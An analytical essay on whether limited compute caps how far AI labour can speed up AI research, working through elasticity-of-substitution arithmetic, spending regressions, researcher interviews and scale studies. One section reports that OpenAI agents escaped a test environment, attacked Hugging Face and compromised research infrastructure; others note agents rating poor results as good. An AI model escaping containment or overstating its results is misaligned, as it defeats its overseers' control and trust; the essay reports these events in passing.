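| Compute grows slowly | Companies keep buying chips, and more efficient code and methods make each test cheaper | Flagship models grow too, and agents use chips themselves |

A good enough theory would make many experiments unnecessary. Language models can already predict some results, and on small, scored tasks, choosing experiments well has roughly halved the compute that agents need. But nobody would use a method in a flagship training run based on a prediction alone.

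Smaller tests can save far more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, so a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the compute. This saves compute only if the small model's result also holds for the large one.

Stopping failing experiments early and avoiding bugs save less compute. Suppose 80 of 100 experiments fail, and each failure is clear halfway through. Stopping those 80 then saves 40% of the compute, so the same amount of compute can run about 1.7 times as many experiments. If bugs had also been spoiling a fifth of the runs, eliminating them would bring the gain to about 2.1 times.

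A laboratory can make that gain only once. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives the sceptic's reply that easy discoveries come first, so a laboratory needs more experiments over time to keep up the same pace. Once its experiments are as efficient as possible, progress slows again unless it gets more chips.

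*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, faster than staff numbers at leading laboratories, which grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But AI labour can grow much faster than either. The paper also quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share had started at 0.1%, for example, agents would have reached 10% of research compute, leaving less for experiments.

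More efficient methods reduce the compute each test needs, and this saving does not run out so quickly. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a laboratory can run twice as many tests at that level. But companies usually put such savings into a better flagship model. If a useful test needs a fixed share of the flagship's compute, say 1%, the laboratory can run no more tests than before. Much of the disagreement about compute is about whether research needs tests close to the size of the flagship.

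### Ten times the labour with the same compute

Economists put the argument into the CES function, with labour and compute as the two inputs instead of separate tasks. With equal weights, the pace of progress is

output = (½ × labour^θ + ½ × compute^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ = 1 − 1/σ, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose labour rises from 1 to 10 while compute stays at 1.

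- If σ is 0.5, θ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (½ × 0.1 + ½) = 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8.
- If σ is 1, the formula becomes a geometric average, and output is √10 = 3.2.
- If σ is 2, θ is ½, and output is (½ × √10 + ½)² = 2.08² = 4.3.

When σ is 0.5, more labour only shrinks the term ½ × 0.1 towards zero, so output can never exceed 1 ÷ ½ = 2. The next table gives the results for larger increases in labour.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 900 | Ceiling |
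|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 240 | None |

The results also depend on the weights given to labour and compute. Equal weights mean that 1% more labour currently helps as much as 1% more compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. If companies divide their money sensibly, compute should also have a weight of about two thirds. With that weight, ten times the labour gives 1.4, 2.2 or 3.0 times the output at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively, and the ceiling on output at an elasticity of 0.5 falls to 1.5 times.

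The supply of compute affects whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that doubling research effort produces between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency, depending on the field. If the number of doublings is above 1, AI systems that did all the research could in principle improve themselves faster and faster. But research effort includes compute as well as labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute is fixed, σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one third, the estimates fall by a factor of three, to about 0.4 to 0.6, and the acceleration dies out.

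None of these results establishes the value of σ for AI research. The value of 0.61 used earlier for tasks doesn't establish it either, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves the bottleneck in experiment compute out of its model.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first direct estimate. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

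Their method relies on the change in prices. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should not. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, then

ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

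so σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it with a regression that allows for fixed differences between the companies, and found 2.58. On this result, labour and compute replace each other easily.

A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the flagship model instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used for training. In this version, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

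The same history can support both answers, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Over several years, its wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was. By the end, the company uses 100 times as much research compute per employee, and its flagship model also takes 100 times as much compute to train.

| What the company buys | Change in its price | Change in quantity per employee | Implied σ |
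|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | A tenth of what it was | 100 times as much | 2 |
| Experiments the size of the flagship | 10 times as much | None | 0 |

In the first row, the company buys a lot of compute because it is cheap. In the second, large experiments have become ten times more expensive, but the company still runs as many per employee as before, as if they were essential.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, but they point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. The second version has a worse problem, because they had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which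 guarantees part of the close fit. The ratio is also in doubt, because Epoch AI estimates, in figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and price calculations. The second version always gave an estimate near or below zero. The first version's estimate was less stable, falling to 1.49 for the years from 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. At 0.89 the speedup again has a ceiling, though a very high one of about 300-fold.

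The employee numbers also included sales and office staff, and counted every employee equally. The estimates therefore don't measure the effect of replacing researchers with better or faster ones. Whitfill and Wu also co-authored the September 2026 overview by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. That seems right, and the overview gives no newer estimate.

### Davidson's reply and the answers to it

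Davidson was replying to an earlier version of the argument from Epoch AI, which took an elasticity of about 0.7 from US manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace, however many brilliant AI researchers a company had. The economic estimates he had heard of implied ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

He thinks these numbers are weak evidence about AI research. Economists measure elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but the argument depends on extrapolating them to increases by a factor of a thousand or a million. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. This might take a factory decades, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days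 or weeks.

Davidson's argument about the quality of labour is stronger. The economic estimates are based on the number of workers, but AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He cites a survey of eight researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. If they are right, better labour could produce a speedup three times the ceiling for σ = 0.5, with no extra chips. The survey is small, but its result fits the evidence that choosing experiments well saves compute.

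Davidson's appeal to intuition is weaker. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. But he acknowledges that someone who believes in the bottleneck would accept a low ceiling.

He also argues that a laboratory needs only one good route to better AI. If it doesn't have enough chips for large training experiments, its researchers can work on the software around a model, or on its data. This works if the other routes can improve AI enough. Once a laboratory has used up the improvements that take little computing power on every route, it still needs large experiments.

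The most important disagreement is about large experiments. Davidson denies that the supply of experiments is fixed, because a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips as methods become more efficient. Critics answer that only experiments close in size to a laboratory's flagship model count, and that the number of these does not rise. Davidson replies that the world's capacity to run such large experiments fell over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

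Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, thinks this argument leaves out how large "small" experiments have become. A test on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to the training run for a flagship model, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Such tests may be large enough to show which ideas work at scale.

If Josephson is right, the absolute size of a test matters rather than its size relative to the flagship. Davidson's evidence would then be less reassuring, because it comes from a decade in which the absolute compute available for a test grew enormously. It can't show how fast research would go if labour grew a thousandfold and compute stayed the same.

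Time may also limit the speedup, even with plenty of chips. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of excellent researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since experiments take time and some have to follow others. If each experiment takes four weeks and depends on the one before, a team can do 13 a year. More researchers help only if they find a way to shorten the experiments or run them side by side.

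Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not stop an acceleration in its early stages. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives 10 times the pace at 0.83 and 32 times at 1, so he understates the difference when he calls it small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives only a 10 to 40% chance that better software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

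### What five researchers expected from 900 times the labour

Researchers who run such experiments disagree as much as the economists do. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. The copies would run on extra chips, and compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

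Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Forethought summarises their answers as progress 2 to 20 times faster. The table converts each researcher's estimates into multiples. The last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller tests where possible |
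|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Very large |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.10 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.20 |

With equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a twofold speedup if σ is 0.5 and a 20-fold speedup if σ is about 0.93. So even the most optimistic of the five answers implies some bottleneck, and all five are far below the speedup that Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 for σ would imply.

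The researchers disagreed mainly about how much compute their experiments waste. One said that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better choices could help a great deal. They also defined "bug" differently. Programming errors waste little compute in large runs, because teams find most of them in small runs first. But one researcher expected a significant gain from having no bugs if the term includes experiments that answer the wrong question.

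Researchers agreed more that small experiments would benefit most, since these are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write their code. But they questioned whether the results carry over to larger models. One researcher gave the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory with only enough chips for small models could have tried this method and dropped it.

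These five people came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before coding agents were useful. In the scenario, the copies have their own chips, so they don't compete with experiments for compute. Such competition would lower the estimates.

### Whether small tests reveal large gains

The history of language models offers better evidence on whether small tests are enough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training methods in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute that 2012 methods needed to reach the same performance.

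They first replaced the components of a small modern model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, such as better data, they could account for less than a 100-fold reduction at small scale.

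In experiments with models of several sizes, the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gains from the other component changes showed almost no such trend.

Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the following gains.

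| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically so that equal multiples count equally. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest test model had 29 million parameters and flagship models are many thousands of times larger. But the first two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference in trend between the two designs was raised or lowered by 25%.

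These results support the bottleneck argument in two ways. A laboratory with fixed compute would lose the part of the gain that comes from training larger models. It might also discard the best ideas, just as the agent in the earlier example rejected a change because it helped only large models.

They also suggest that new ideas account for less of past progress than it seemed. Suppose a company trains ever larger models with one unchanged method. Its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, even though nobody had invented anything, and would not improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Forecasters who assume that more researchers would have sped up all of this progress are therefore probably too optimistic.

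However, Gundlach and colleagues used only small models to discover that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They compared several sizes and looked at the trend, and any laboratory can do the same with a new idea. A series of small tests may therefore reveal a gain that depends on scale, even though such a gain is hard to find in a single small test.

Such trends can mislead, though. The 3.7-fold gain in the table came from correcting a 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. The rule was based on small models and recommended too little text for large ones. Other researchers corrected it in 2022 with better experiments. AI systems doing research with small tests might make similar mistakes more often, or they might be better at noticing when a trend is unreliable.

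Josephson and colleagues reached similar conclusions by reviewing published methods and testing some on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any model size together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.5. The team credits the Transformer with 10- to 50-fold savings or more at large scale. Multi-query attention saves memory while a model is running, but its value became clear only some time after its introduction in 2019, because the original test models were too small for memory to matter much. However, Josephson's team relied on the literature to judge whether most methods need scale, and did not test each one at several sizes.

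The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test case because US export controls limited its access to the best chips. The final training run for its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scarce compute evidently did not prevent large gains in efficiency. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and millions of chip-hours is still a lot of compute. The case shows that a laboratory can do well with a tenth of a rival's compute for one model, though not that more labour could make up for having almost no compute.

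Other evidence suggests that small models have also improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues write that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed the same, so these savings did not depend on ever larger models. GPT-2 is much larger than the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that fixed compute would slow progress rather than stop it.

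The history of network designs may also be a poor guide to whether computing power limits the speedup. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most findings on how the results of reinforcement learning depend on scale remain unpublished.

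### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

A sudden loss of compute would be a good test of whether labour can replace it. OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 were close to such a test. According to Fortune (2026), a group of the company's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the stricter system that followed.

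On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions for its Astra models only, after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as many chips as Astra. If Astra had been using 100 chips, it lost 59 and the others gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% rise, so the others had been using about 290. The total therefore fell by only about 2%.

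In response to the restrictions, OpenAI's researchers moved the chips to other experiments that were already waiting, rather than replacing compute with labour. This fits the idea that experiments were already short of compute, since we would not expect idle chips to be back in use within a week if ideas were the scarcer input. But it is almost no evidence about σ, because total compute hardly changed and OpenAI did not report whether research slowed.

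The sharp fall in July came when OpenAI had chips that its teams could not use for reinforcement learning until they had rebuilt their workflows. Labour was the bottleneck during those weeks, and faster engineering would have brought the chips back into use sooner. The figures are a poor measure of ordinary research, because they cover only reinforcement learning and because most of the Astra runs for much of that period were tests of the new safeguards.

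OpenAI says that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. This follows from the CES function if σ is below 1, because the scarcer input then increasingly limits output. The function doesn't show how soon this would happen.

### How to measure the elasticity

A planned experiment would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much each discovers. They also propose testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary both labour and compute between teams. They recognise this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

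The survey would be easy to run, but σ would be hard to estimate from the answers. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.46 if it is 2. No manager can guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The value of σ, like the elasticity between tasks, matters little for gains of this size.

Ten times the labour would separate the three cases much more clearly, with speedups of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times. A laboratory could try this by giving some teams ten times the usual budget for agents but the same chips for experiments as everyone else. If those teams progressed no faster, the reason could be a shortage of chips, or it could be that ten times as many agents don't provide ten times the useful labour because they all lack the same skills. To tell which, the laboratory would also have to give some of these teams more chips.

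## Whether a large speedup requires general intelligence

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips may find that gaps in its AI's skills slow it down. How much the gaps matter depends on what people expect AI to achieve, and discussions of the subject often mix up three claims:

1. AI makes AI research several times faster while people stay in charge.
2. AI does all of AI research without people.
3. AI does every kind of human work at least as well as people.

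Claim 3 requires general intelligence in every field, and claim 2 seems to require it at least in AI research. Claim 1 may not require it at all. One way to check is to imagine systems with one perfect skill and no others.

### Three imagined systems

The hypothetical project used earlier takes 100 hours: 50 of coding, 15 of monitoring runs, 15 of analysis, 10 of deciding what to do and 10 of communicating.

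Suppose a laboratory has a perfect programmer with no research judgement. It writes correct code instantly and keeps every run going, so coding and monitoring take no human time. People still choose the idea, design the comparison, interpret the result and tell their colleagues. These tasks take 35 hours, so the project goes 2.9 times faster. Analysis might also get easier, because nobody has to wonder whether a low score comes from a bug. If that halved the analysis time, the speedup would be 3.6. But a programmer without judgement builds exactly what people ask for, so their instructions have to be precise. If writing them took five extra hours, the speedup would fall from 2.9 to 2.5.

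Researchers could gain more if they found a use for unlimited code, such as testing ten variants of an idea instead of two. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, Jones's formula gives an 8.2-fold speedup. But testing ten variants takes five times as much compute as testing two, so the gain depends mostly on how much compute is available for experiments.

Now suppose the laboratory has an AI that judges ideas perfectly but can't code. People still write the code, run it and analyse the results. The AI saves only the ten hours of deciding, which makes a single project 1.1 times faster. Its main benefit is preventing projects that would fail. If one idea in ten works, a team without the AI goes through nine failures for each success. The time saved by avoiding those failures depends on how soon the team would have noticed each one.

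| When the team abandons a bad idea | Hours per success without the judge | Hours per success with the judge | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 hours | 1,000 | 90 | 11 |
| After 50 hours | 550 | 90 | 6.1 |
| After 10 hours | 190 | 90 | 2.1 |

The judge also saves the compute that failed experiments would have used, so it is more valuable when compute is scarce. Two participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI could easily produce many ideas and that telling good ones from bad was harder. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. If so, a judge that found those few would be more valuable than it appears in the table, where every success counts equally.

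A perfect judge probably could not be a narrow system, though. Small fine-tuned models can pick the better of two published methods fairly often. But a system that was always right about an untested change to a flagship model would have to understand how the network design, the data and the chips affect one another, which is most of what a senior researcher knows.

The third system, an optimiser that works only on tasks with a score, is the closest to current AI. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research in spring 2026, its chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks fairly little of today's AI research consists of tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. His examples of such tasks include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools, and improving prompts against a good benchmark.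 Speeding up a full-scale training run often doesn't qualify, because confirming that a change does no harm may take another expensive run.

If scored tasks take up 15% of research hours, as assumed earlier, this optimiser could make research at most about 1.2 times faster. If people could turn half of the work into scored tasks, the limit would rise to 2 times, and at 80% it would be 5 times. People would then spend much of their time designing scores and checking that the optimiser hadn't exploited flaws in them.

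Greenblatt also considers an extreme case, in which AI does every easily checked task a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today's AI at anything else. He thinks research would still accelerate massively, probably by a very different route, such as finding improvements through small experiments alone. This is a guess, but it shows a weakness in the 15% calculation, which assumes that people would keep doing the same projects. With unlimited optimisation, they would look hard for ways to avoid large experiments. Their success would depend on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

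Two narrow skills can speed up research more together than their separate gains suggest. If the team abandons bad ideas after 10 hours, the programmer alone speeds it up 2.9 times and the judge alone 2.1 times. With both, people spend 25 hours per success instead of 190, a speedup of 7.6 times, even though they still do all the analysis and communication. By this arithmetic, a doubling or tripling doesn't require general intelligence. Getting a tenfold speedup from the same arithmetic requires either several very strong skills or favourable assumptions about compute and wasted work.

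### Helping researchers instead of replacing them

The AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka argues that forecasters look at the wrong thing when they ask how much research AI can do alone. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, he says that for now companies can gain more by having people and AI do research together. The aim is to shorten the researcher's feedback loop, the time between having an idea and learning from the result. He lists tasks that would help:

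- turning instructions into code, whether they are detailed or vague
- working out what the researcher meant and building that
- learning what a particular researcher wants by working with them over time
- running experiments and fixing minor technical faults
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic
- finding anomalies in data
- monitoring experiments, reporting on them and raising the alarm when something looks wrong

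These tasks take up a lot of a researcher's time. A company can hire engineers to do them, but the researcher then has to explain the work to them. The tasks are also easier to train for than research as a whole, because a company can generate many examples with clear right answers. For example, it can put a subtle bug into a training program and reward a model for finding it. It can also record its own researchers at their keyboards and train models to imitate them. Research taste is much harder to teach this way, because people may not find out whether an idea was good until long after somebody proposed it. Paleka therefore thinks that companies can speed up their researchers a lot without any new invention in machine learning.

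Events have largely supported his view. Agents at OpenAI took over much of the monitoring and technical help while researchers were still complaining about the agents' judgement. But his title overstates the case. An agent may fail at whole projects because it misunderstands what people want or doesn't notice its own mistakes, and either weakness would also make it a poor assistant. Learning over several months what a researcher wants also isn't a very narrow skill. A test of independent research therefore gives some evidence of how much an agent would speed up research, though a low score doesn't rule out a large speedup.

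### Fast labour of ordinary quality

Greenblatt's argument also has AI working under human direction, but it relies more on the speed and quantity of the AI's work. He believes a lot of AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on clever ideas. Engineers with unremarkable taste could therefore speed up progress a lot if they were fast enough, and he thought AI might resemble such engineers once its taste had improved moderately. People would still supply the ideas and some of the judgement, but an agent might do months of work on its own.

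Extra work by AI agents can partly make up for their poor judgement. When Greenblatt automated small safety research projects, the agents made some bad choices and sometimes rated poor results as good. He often compensated by having them work much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. They were able to do chunks of fairly straightforward projects that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks.

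The approach worked much better on some projects than on others. Greenblatt had agents attempt two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years, and he estimates they did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On an AI research task where the starting solution was already very good, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly made small adjustments, and they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's estimates from early 2026, but they suggest plentiful labour helps most where there is a lot of known work left to do. A laboratory probably has more of that work left on its internal tools than on its main training recipe.

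Ordinary engineering could be very valuable to AI companies even though they haven't hired many more engineers. They can't hire a person who works ten times as fast as everyone else, day and night, and ten ordinary engineers are a poor substitute because they have to divide the work and explain it to one another.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked a tenth as fast, so a large increase in labour could matter a lot too. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it, because labour can be essential today even if much more of it would add little. For example, with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress 5.5 times slower,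 while increasing it tenfold makes progress only 1.8 times faster.

Greenblatt doesn't think quantity is enough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a mid-2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre research isn't very helpful. This is consistent with his argument about fast engineers, because people provide the ideas in that argument. But it means the size of the speedup depends on how many agents a good researcher can direct.

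### Work that is hard to hand over

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, argues that a project is not a set of tasks. He points out that an engineer who finishes one part of a project also understands the problem a little better, and may have found a useful way to test the program or noticed something odd about the data. Twenty such hints may eventually lead to a new approach to the whole project. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody combines the hints.

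Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. Newman compares the first version of Google Docs, which took three people about four months, with Scalyr, a system for analysing computer logs that took about 100 person-years. The Google Docs team could keep the program in their heads and fix problems as they came up. At Scalyr, a senior engineer had to look at a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a category of them. Engineers took years to learn to do this, partly by working on that system. Newman concludes that an AI able to complete one-year projects may still struggle with much larger ones.

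AI research may be easier in this respect. A language-model researcher told Newman that an average project lasts three or four months and that even major ones rarely exceed nine. But a flagship model combines many such projects. Newman quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, as saying that processes one or two people used to manage now need several teams, whose work all has to go into a few models a year. Lambert now spends much of his time predicting obstacles and finding the resources to remove them.

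Agents have become better at learning on the job, though they still don't match experienced staff. Greenblatt estimates that an agent can learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person does in a few weeks. After that its understanding levels off, well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. He thinks that models from 2024 and early 2025 reached only the level of a person's first day.

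Long projects without clear feedback are a further difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmark results don't reflect researchers' ambiguous goals or the long wait to find out whether a new algorithm improved a model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra chip time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

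The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. They also finished with hours to spare and less than half the model budget spent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

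Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and better models have come out since. Even so, the result is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not replace researchers on open-ended questions. It is much weaker evidence against a speedup from supervised agents. A supervisor who looked at the work after the first day could probably have seen that the datasets were too small and sent the agent back to the original idea.

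But such supervision takes time. The perfect programmer left people with 35 hours of work on the 100-hour project. If they needed another 15 hours to give agents background knowledge, coordinate them and correct their course, the speedup would fall from 2.9 to 2. Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, which comments on Anthropic's study of its own staff, argues more generally that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Keeping the agents busy is one new demand on their attention.

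### Whether a system that did all AI research would already be general

A common objection to stories about rapid AI progress is that a narrow system can't fully automate research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. Researchers also have to use many kinds of software, work with other people, keep long projects on track and often handle equipment. By the article's count, only six of the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The article concludes that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, AI will also be able to do most other jobs.

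This is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, which needs no wet-lab experiments. Chan and colleagues think that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it, and more data about their own work than about anyone else's. Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that companies will put off training for unrelated skills as long as they can still speed up their own research. He therefore expects automation to reach teachers and fiction writers later than AI researchers, but more suddenly.

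Whether full automation requires general intelligence also depends on how full automation is defined. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable once AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A system could meet this definition without doing every task a researcher does if it got the same results another way. Anthropic describes full automation as a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". The successor has to be useful to customers in many fields, so the system building it needs some way to tell whether the successor is good at law or medicine. That takes broader knowledge than making a small model train faster.

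The objection is therefore mostly right about claim 2. A system that could do all AI research would need very broad abilities within that field, even if it skipped some tasks that people do. But the objection doesn't show that claim 2 implies claim 3, and it doesn't weaken claim 1, in which people do whatever AI can't. The evidence for the three claims also differs.

| Claim | Most relevant evidence | Weaker evidence that people often cite |
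|---|---|---|
| Several-fold speedup with people in charge | Trials that measure time saved; METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models improve | Agents' failures at whole projects |
| Full automation of AI research | Open-ended projects without human help, such as those of Kirgis and colleagues | The share of code that AI writes |
| Competence at all human work | Tests in many occupations, including long jobs with real clients | Records in AI research contests |

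Greenblatt and Patel disagree about how quickly claim 3 would follow claim 2. Greenblatt expects that AI will probably beat people at every job within a year of fully automating AI research. He thinks developers can train models to adapt quickly to new situations, so a model could learn chip manufacturing on the job without having trained on it. Patel doubts this, because a company can't put a trade negotiation or a year of running a business into a training exercise, and very clever people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. Neither has direct evidence about systems that capable. Greenblatt adds that AI could transform the world without being good at politics, if it were good enough at research on AI, chips, robots and factories.

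### Whether the gaps close by themselves

A skill gap in an AI system may not last long, because the company can use faster research to work on it. Paleka points out that AI companies know their own bottlenecks, can choose to train models for those tasks, and benefit directly when it works. If researchers are losing time to bad experiment design, the company can collect examples of good and bad designs and train the next model on them. Greenblatt suggests also turning the agents' real experiments into training exercises once people know the results.

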